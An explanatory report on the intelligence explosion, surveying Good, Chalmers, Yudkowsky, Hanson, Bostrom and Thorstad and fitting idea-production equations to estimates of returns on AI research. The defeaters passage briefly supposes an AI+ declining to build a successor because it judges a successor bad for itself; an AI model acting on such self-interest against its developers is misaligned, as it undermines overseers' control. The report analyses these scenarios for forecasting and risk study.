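# The intelligence explosion, and whether it would make this century unique in cosmic history

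## What is claimed, and where the two claims come from

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems building better AI systems, so that years of advances fit into months or less. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea around 1960. It remained marginal for decades, but AI companies now discuss it as something they might bring about. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, count self-improvement among four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working for years, across a very broad range of tasks.

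Some people who expect an intelligence explosion also claim that it would be the most important event since the Big Bang, and that being alive shortly before it is extraordinary luck. This second claim is about our century's place in the history of the universe, and it does not follow from the first, which is about how a technology grows.

An intelligence explosion could stall before it had any obvious consequences beyond Earth. AI systems might do ten years' worth of AI research in one year, then run out of good ideas or chips, leaving the world with machines somewhat better than its best engineers. Genewein and colleagues allow that self-improvement could fizzle out fairly quickly. But an explosion would not need cosmic stakes to deserve attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a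 few years. They worry about new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies, which would be serious even if their effects were confined to Earth.

Conversely, this century could be pivotal without an intelligence explosion. A nuclear war that ended civilisation would make it pivotal even if AI played no part. Or machines might reach superintelligence gradually over the next seventy years, at the pace of ordinary industrial progress, and then spread through the galaxy.

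### Turing, von Neumann and Good

The worry about machines that outthink people is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, expected machines that learn from experience to overtake people's "feeble powers". Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's remarks from the same year, that a thinking machine might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" Turing thought that even if people could still switch the machines off, the species would feel "greatly humbled". These remarks compare machines' ability with ours and don't depend on machines designing other machines.

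The word "singularity" entered the subject through the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In an obituary, *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. This is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention thinking machines. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, concluded that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress. If so, von Neumann had something close to the second claim, a break in history that sets one period apart, without the first.

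Good (1959) introduced the feedback argument in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He reasoned that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will clearly occur at that point. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

The most quoted version of the argument came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so a machine of this kind could design others better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore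 be the last invention people need ever make. Good added a condition, which later writers often omit, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

"Unquestionably" is a strong word here, because Good's sentence only gives a reason to expect one better machine. Good doesn't say how much better it would be, how long the design work would take, or whether the machine after that would be harder to design. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left the repetition implicit: a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each must be better at AI research than the last for the process to continue. David Chalmers, also a philosopher, rebuilt Good's argument with explicit premises.

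Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He also thought the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, because other machines would be designing them.

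### Three ideas under one name

By the 2000s, "singularity" had come to mean several things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk and an advocate of the intelligence explosion idea, sorted these meanings into three schools.

Accelerating change is the school of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. It holds that new technology helps people develop more technology, so change was faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago, and is faster still today. Its strong form holds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to estimate when AI will arrive.

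The event horizon school is Vinge's. He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would pull ahead of us in a similar way. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter-than-human mind would do. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move next, you would have to play as well as it did. Vinge still predicted when the singularity would come, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

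Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, which borrows from nuclear physics, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each fission in a growing chain reaction triggers, on average, more than one further fission.

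Yudkowsky separated the schools to argue that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions contradict one another. For example, extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts Vinge, who thought such a forecast impossible. It also contradicts Good, because progress after an explosion would run far ahead of the old trend. Evidence for one school can therefore count against another, and a smooth exponential curve in some measure of computing is not in itself evidence of an explosion.

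This report concerns only the third idea, and uses "the singularity" to mean the historical event that an intelligence explosion would bring about. Mathematicians have an older use for the word, to describe a quantity that passes every finite level before some fixed date, which this report calls finite-time blow-up. Genewein and colleagues note that people commonly speak of a singularity even when the growth they have in mind does not blow up in this way.

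### What goes round the loop

AI research and development is the work of making the next AI system: thinking up designs, writing code, preparing data, running experiments and interpreting the results. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI contributes to that work, however much of it people still do. Ord uses the term just as broadly, including for cases where people do nearly everything or where the gains soon run out. In this sense it has already begun. AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation at the core of neural networks, and have helped write their successors' code. We can infer little from that alone about whether an explosion will follow. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord said he thought self-improvement probably would not cause one.

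AI improves through hardware, meaning more and better chips, and through software, meaning better algorithms, data and code. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, the computation a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by about 2.5, while better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by a little over eleven each year, which they round down to ten. Software progress has therefore been a large part of the total even with people doing most of the research, and it is the part that AI can most easily take over, because all of it happens on computers.

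Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three feedback loops by what the AI improves:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new leading model |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to change factories and produce a stock of new chips |
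| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory |

They expect AI to automate the work in that order. A software-driven explosion would need only the software loop, with the stock of hardware roughly fixed, and it is the version that could come most suddenly. But Davidson and colleagues stress that even if the software loop is too weak to produce an explosion, the chip loops could still produce one later and more gradually. So even a good argument that software research must soon hit diminishing returns would not rule out an explosion.

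The loop can also produce two kinds of gain. Training is the long computation that creates a model, and inference is the computation each copy uses while it works. Better training produces a more capable researcher, while cheaper inference makes it possible to run more researchers of the same ability. The second effect can be very large even if the best models become no more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that needs a billion dollars of computation today would need about a quarter of a million in six years. It is harder to determine whether a million extra copies would contribute as much to research as one more capable model.

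"Takeoff" usually means the passage from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, records two ways of measuring its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses calendar time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the growth of the world economy, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still feel like an upheaval, and it is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

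Bostrom's fast takeoff, which many writers call a hard takeoff, is harder to reconcile with the delays in the table, because a process that has to wait three months for each new model can't finish in a few days. Davidson and colleagues think an extremely sudden takeoff is unlikely for this reason. They add, though, that some improvements, such as further tuning of a finished model, take much less time, and that the delays might shrink as AI speeds up the work.

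### The second claim

Many who take the explosion seriously compare it only with other events in human history. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Singularity Institute, wrote in *My Own Story*, a chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, that the singularity "will be the most important event in our history". Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, made a larger claim in *Why Now?*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit. Tallinn (2012) said that being alive in this century and having a part in it "seems to be a mind-boggling privilege", because the singularity he expected might be bigger than anything else that ever happens in the universe.

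That sentence contains two claims. The cosmic importance claim is that the singularity would be the most important event in the history of the universe, or of our part of it. The privilege claim is that living in the century when it happens is extraordinarily lucky. A person could accept the first claim and still doubt the second, as Tallinn did. He compared our luck to a lottery win so improbable that the winner should suspect they had misread the rules, and he spent most of the talk looking for a way to make our position less surprising. He assumed a hard takeoff without arguing for it.

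To get from Good's sentence to Tallinn's, one has to accept quite a lot. An intelligence explosion requires that:

- people build AI systems that can do AI research about as well as the best human researchers, a point on which the present share of AI in that research is the most direct evidence;
- each gain in those systems speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it down;
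- the time for one trip round the loop is short, or becomes short, and the ceiling on further progress is far away;
- shortages of chips, data or experiments, or decisions by governments and companies, do not stall the loop early.

The cosmic importance and privilege claims add further steps:

- the machines that result go on to change the universe on a scale that no earlier event has matched;
- finding ourselves just before such an event is real luck, and not a sign that we have misjudged the event or the kind of universe we live in;
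- people alive now can affect how it turns out, if the privilege is to consist in more than a good view.

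## The argument, premise by premise

Good's sentence leaves out several assumptions. With those written in, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing intelligent machines is one of those activities.
3. A machine that surpasses people at design can design a better machine than the best that people can design.
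4. Each new machine gains enough design ability to make the next gain at least as useful as the last.
5. Nothing stops the machines from doing what they are able to do.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the first such machine can improve on itself, because people designed it and it can design better machines than they can. Premises 4 and 5 extend that one improvement to a long series.

Premise 3 assumes more than it seems to. A designer can surpass people by reaching the same design in half the time, or at a tenth of the cost. A machine that was better only in those ways would speed up research but couldn't design anything that people could not. Premise 1 is stronger than it has to be, because a machine that was hopeless at diplomacy could still start the loop if it excelled at AI research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks Good's ultraintelligent machine would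 be sufficient to start an explosion but is far more than necessary.

### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the growth of machine intelligence into three stages. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if progress were much too slow to call an explosion.

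He gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half.

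Whether AI+ follows depends on how people make the AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that people do not produce geniuses by getting better at it. Simulating a brain more exactly has the same limitation, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this step in the argument looks stronger now than it did when Chalmers wrote.

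The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument again, in the form of a mathematical induction. Suppose the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its creator, and every system in the series can create a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself. After n generations, intelligence is at least δⁿ times its starting level. If δ is 1.1, and AI++ means a hundred times the human level, the series reaches that level within 49 generations.

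The argument's key assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". This is a more exact form of premise 4. The argument only needs it to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, over enough generations to reach AI++.

The argument also works if intelligence is not a single thing. Chalmers shows that it needs only some ability, such as programming, where having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with still more. But a runaway increase in programming ability would matter beyond programming only if other abilities rose with it, and he finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

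### Ten per cent a generation

Chalmers recognises that gains might shrink. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying these gains together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …) gives a total that approaches about 1.214, so the machines would keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21% above where they started.

Gains can also shrink more slowly. For example, if each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The table shows ability as a multiple of the starting level in all three cases.

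| Generations | 10% every time | Gain halves each time | 10% divided by generation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

In the last column, ability grows without limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. So diminishing returns don't always impose a limit, but growth without one may still be too slow for people to notice as an explosion.

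All three series begin with the same 10% gain, so it is hard to learn much from a single success, yet that is Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a relatively small difference in design ability made "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". He therefore expects a 10% gain in ability to yield breakthroughs worth significantly more than 10% in the next generation.

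Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example shows returns at only one point, the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. It is also not obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

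These objections seem right to the extent that the Turing example can't support a claim about fifty generations. Chalmers had called proportionality perhaps the most promising place for opponents to attack, and in 2012 he said he was mildly disappointed that nobody who replied to him in a special journal issue had concentrated on it.

### What might intervene

Even if the induction is sound, it only establishes what the machines could do. Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with "absent defeaters". In his paper, a defeater is something that prevents a system from using an ability it has. A ceiling on intelligence is not a defeater, because machines at the ceiling would have no ability to go further. The phrase can look like cheating when read more broadly. A listener at one of his talks, writing for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, took it to mean "absent anything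 that may get in the way".

Some defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others concern motivation. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor, because its designers made it that way or because it concluded that a successor would be bad for it.

Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. He asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government might try to block AI+ because of the danger. They agreed that it would not, since that would make a foreign power more likely to develop AI+ first. One could also argue that a single AI+ system strongly motivated to create successors would be enough to cause an explosion. Chalmers accepts this if that system is the first AI+, but other AI+ systems might be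 able to restrain one that came later.

### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky treats premise 4 as a question about investment. A mind can work to improve its own thinking by obtaining more or faster computers, or better algorithms. He asks how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

He returns to nuclear fission, this time with the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A fission reaction grows when k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without them k would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

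The uranium example shows that the size of the return and the wait for it are separate quantities. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and minds may be nothing like uranium. His "intelligence explosion" has a return well above 1 and a short wait, with no need to build chip factories first. He calls the result an "intelligence fizzle" if the return is below 1 and an "intelligence combustion" if it is slightly above 1.

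Self-improvement that fizzles out is easy to find in existing software. An optimising compiler rewrites programs to run faster, and a programmer can run one on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, so that it can do 20% more optimising in the same time. If the benefit is proportional, the next version is 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and later versions approach a limit of 25%.

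Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, came closer to Good's loop. It searched for good ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could apply those rules to the rules themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. Eurisko designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a person before. Its progress then stalled, even though Lenat helped by pruning the rules himself, because each improvement led to too few new ones. Yudkowsky attributes this to Eurisko having no abstract understanding of what it was changing, so that it was searching more or less blindly.

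Eurisko's failure shows that a program's ability to rewrite itself is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion. But Eurisko was far below human level at research, so its failure is weak evidence about a machine near or above that level.

Yudkowsky cites the evolution of the human brain as evidence that the return could be high. Natural selection is slow and wasteful, and it worked in much the same way throughout. Yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, he argues, the fossil record should show the later steps taking much longer.

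He adds an argument about energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, natural selection could have kept the old level of thinking and shrunk the brain to save food. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So larger brains must still have been producing extra thinking, and that thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

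Yudkowsky then "folds" this curve in on itself. He gives the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed were proportional to the distance already covered, that distance would grow exponentially. Evolution works at a roughly constant rate, like the labourer, whereas a machine that improves itself would speed up as it progressed. Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving mind should either get stuck, as Eurisko did, or start improving rapidly, and that steady progress is unlikely.

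The evidence from brains covers returns only up to the human level. Yudkowsky calls his summary of it heavily oversimplified, noting that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period and that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to examine the fossils. Engineers also work differently from evolution, and may find some steps easier and others harder. The evidence does count against the idea that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve at every level. Yudkowsky's prediction of getting stuck or breaking through concerns a mind improving itself without outside help, so we can't infer much from it about a loop in which people still do part of the work.

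### The objection from computational complexity

In many computer science problems, the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If improving an AI is like that, exponentially more work will produce only steady gains. An AI that put w units of work into improving itself would get back something like log(w) units, and reinvesting them would hardly help. With natural logarithms, a million units of work would return about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those would raise the return by roughly one part in a million.

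Chess fits this pattern to some extent. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant amount to the depth a fixed program can search, and therefore to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating represent substantial improvements in play. Yudkowsky also points out that chess algorithms had recently been improving much faster than chess hardware.

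His main reply again draws on the brain. Modern people did not need brains a hundred times larger than those of *Australopithecus*, so at least over that range, greater intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware. Besides, the hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Engineers lay out computer chips without finding the best possible layout, and an AI designing its successor could settle for good answers too. So complexity theory doesn't rule out high returns, although it is a reason to expect that adding computing power alone will bring smaller and smaller gains.

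### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Hanson mainly disputed the idea that one small team, or one machine, could improve itself in private until it overtook everyone else.

Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had already tried something similar. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build better tools still. His team followed that plan for years, and in 1968 it showed an audience the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought useful tools also depend on "thousands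 of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so he did not blame the outcome on a few missing insights.

He was just as doubtful about the mathematics. In a real economy dozens of things speed one another up, and their combined effect is usually ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that reinforce each other and leaves out the rest, including diminishing returns, can build a model in which growth becomes infinite. A real explosion would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything that slows it.

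Yudkowsky replied that the human brain had stayed fixed throughout all past growth. Writing and science changed what people knew and how they worked, but nobody could use them to redesign the brain itself. An AI could redesign its own mind, so the growth rates of past economies would be a poor guide. Hanson answered that this theory was new and untested, while his own estimates used ideas about innovation that social scientists had long examined.

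In the comments, Yudkowsky said that human thinking has many visible flaws, so a machine could go well past us just by correcting them. Hanson did not see how that followed, since he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. His objection seems fair, because visible flaws are evidence that something better is possible, but not of how much work it would take to find.

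Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that lists fifteen objections in one sentence. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces it in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argued, for example, that the high-level design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that Hanson's citations gave weaker support than his wording suggested.

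According to Yudkowsky, Hanson still expected machine intelligence to make the world economy double every month to every year. Growth that fast could easily fit years of AI progress into months. So even if Hanson was right about small teams, an explosion could still happen across many companies and millions of machines, which premise 4 allows.

### How fast, and for how long

Some of the disagreement comes from people defending claims of very different strength. According to Thorstad, the strong claim has to assert that growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents will accelerate, and keep accelerating, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

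Ordinary exponential growth may not be fast enough for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. So most versions of the argument assume faster growth. Thorstad quotes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

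The argument also requires fast growth to last. In 1960 researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and it reached infinity in 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and there are now a little over eight billion people.

Thorstad's definition is demanding enough to exclude an intelligence explosion that ran for a few years and then stalled. He distinguishes the claim he criticizes from weaker claims about economic growth, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

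Bostrom's own argument, in *Superintelligence* (2014), starts from a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose the AI does the work itself, so optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly.

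Bostrom gets the falling version by supposing that AI systems double in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, as he thought chips and software had more or less done. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because keeping chip progress on course took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The number of transistors on a chip also doesn't measure intelligence. It rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

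Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as more training data and better hardware. Thorstad grants that these would help, but sees no reason to think they would help for long enough. He thinks the suggestion that one clever software insight might be all that is missing restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

Thorstad makes a good case that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has shown that growth would be sustained. His further conclusion that sustained growth is unlikely rests partly on treating it as an extraordinary claim that starts with a low probability. Someone who finds the idea less extraordinary could accept all his criticisms and remain undecided.

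Premise 4 is an empirical claim about growth rates, whether it is stated in terms of proportionality, returns on reinvestment or recalcitrance. We can't work out from a definition of intelligence whether the gains stay at 10% or halve each time. Fossil skulls and the history of computer chips offer only indirect evidence. We can test the premise more directly by measuring how much AI progress each increase in research effort has produced so far, and whether that yield is falling slowly enough for better researchers to make up the difference.

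## The growth equation: do better researchers outrun harder problems?

Economists who study innovation have an equation for how research effort turns into progress. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. In words and symbols, it is:

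growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Multiplying both sides by A gives the amount of progress per unit of time:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If doubling the number of researchers always doubled progress, λ would be 1. Usually progress less than doubles, because some researchers try the same things and others have to wait for a colleague's result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.75, doubling the team multiplies progress by 2^0.75, or about 1.68. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of earlier estimates that found the effect to be fairly strong.

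The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, once A has doubled, the same team can achieve only about 71% of its earlier growth rate. Economists call this "fishing out", because researchers tend to catch the easy ideas first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example from AI, where developers once made an easy gain by removing duplicated text from the web pages they trained on. Nobody can make that discovery again.

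If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate falls forever. Jones argues that modern economies have kept growing because the number of researchers has kept rising.

### Harder to find, but how much harder?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in a range of industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, research effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher was falling sharply. Their best-known figure is the eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad used against Bostrom.

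This establishes only that β is above zero. An intelligence explosion depends on how β compares with λ.

Suppose technology (A) and research labour (L) both grow at steady rates. For this to hold, L^λ has to grow at the same rate as A^β, which means the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L equals λ/β. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, or r, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research labour.

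Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or about once every two years. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is only a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5 for chips, even though ideas for improving them became much harder to find.

For the American economy as a whole, r is far lower. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives Bloom and colleagues' value as about 0.32, meaning that productivity rose only about 25% when research effort doubled. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation, it got about 0.25.

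The gap between 5 and 0.32 comes partly from the choice of units. Measuring the usefulness of computers instead of counting transistors would give a smaller r for chips. To apply the equation to self-improving AI, we need to measure progress by how much research the improved systems can do.

### When software supplies the labour

In an ordinary industry, a discovery such as a more drought-resistant wheat doesn't create more researchers. But better AI software might itself carry out more AI research.

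Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the number of chips they run on stays fixed. Let A now stand for software quality, measured by how much research labour a given amount of computation can supply. The total labour is then:

L = C × A

where C is the fixed stock of computation. If a new algorithm halves the computation that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them.

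This workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. An AI system working on a research task uses about half a million tokens to do what might take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also assume that systems as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

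Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = θ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c combines the constants. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Suppose software quality doubles. The workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining problems are harder, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

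Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above 1. In this equation, acceleration also leads to finite-time blow-up, because doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite period.

Writers use the letter r for different things. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Like the returns to research effort, this exponent crosses 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise the two generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

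Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this model in 2025 to argue for a software-driven explosion in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They ask whether software progress would speed up or fade if AI systems could do all of AI research but nobody added any chips. The answer depends on r, which they estimate for several kinds of software by dividing the rate at which programs became more efficient by the rate at which research inputs grew. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. If AI software behaves similarly, each doubling of research labour leads to at least one more doubling, and an explosion is a serious possibility.

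A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates what would happen next. It holds computation constant, including for experiments, and lets research labour rise in proportion to software quality. Tadepalli lists the paper's central value of r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The argument improves on Chalmers's because it replaces his assumption that gains stay proportionate with a number that people can try to measure. But it assumes that the relation between effort and progress will be the same for millions of AI systems as it was for a much smaller number of people.

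### Estimating r

The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test each proposed change, so there is a record of how many tests they ran and how much stronger the program became. Epoch AI used the number of tests to measure research effort, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced it. It found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is slightly below the threshold, but uncertain enough that the true value could be above it.

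Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software. The central estimates were all above 1, but each was based on a single figure for the average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing in the field. Epoch AI therefore put more weight on chess, and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for a software-driven explosion.

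Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended this work to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in each of three subfields, and took existing estimates of how fast the software in each had improved. They then used these data to narrow a wide range of possible values for λ and β. Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9.

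The 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Even the result for language models depends on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill also measured it by the inputs at OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold, while language model software became about three times as efficient each year. They give computation about two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third. This gives an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from counting papers.

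Neither measure is very good. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that came from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's inputs misses everything its staff learned from academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

Bloom and colleagues had the same trouble with other technologies. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but the research behind it included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out how to add up that work. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. They report that often no available measure passes this test.

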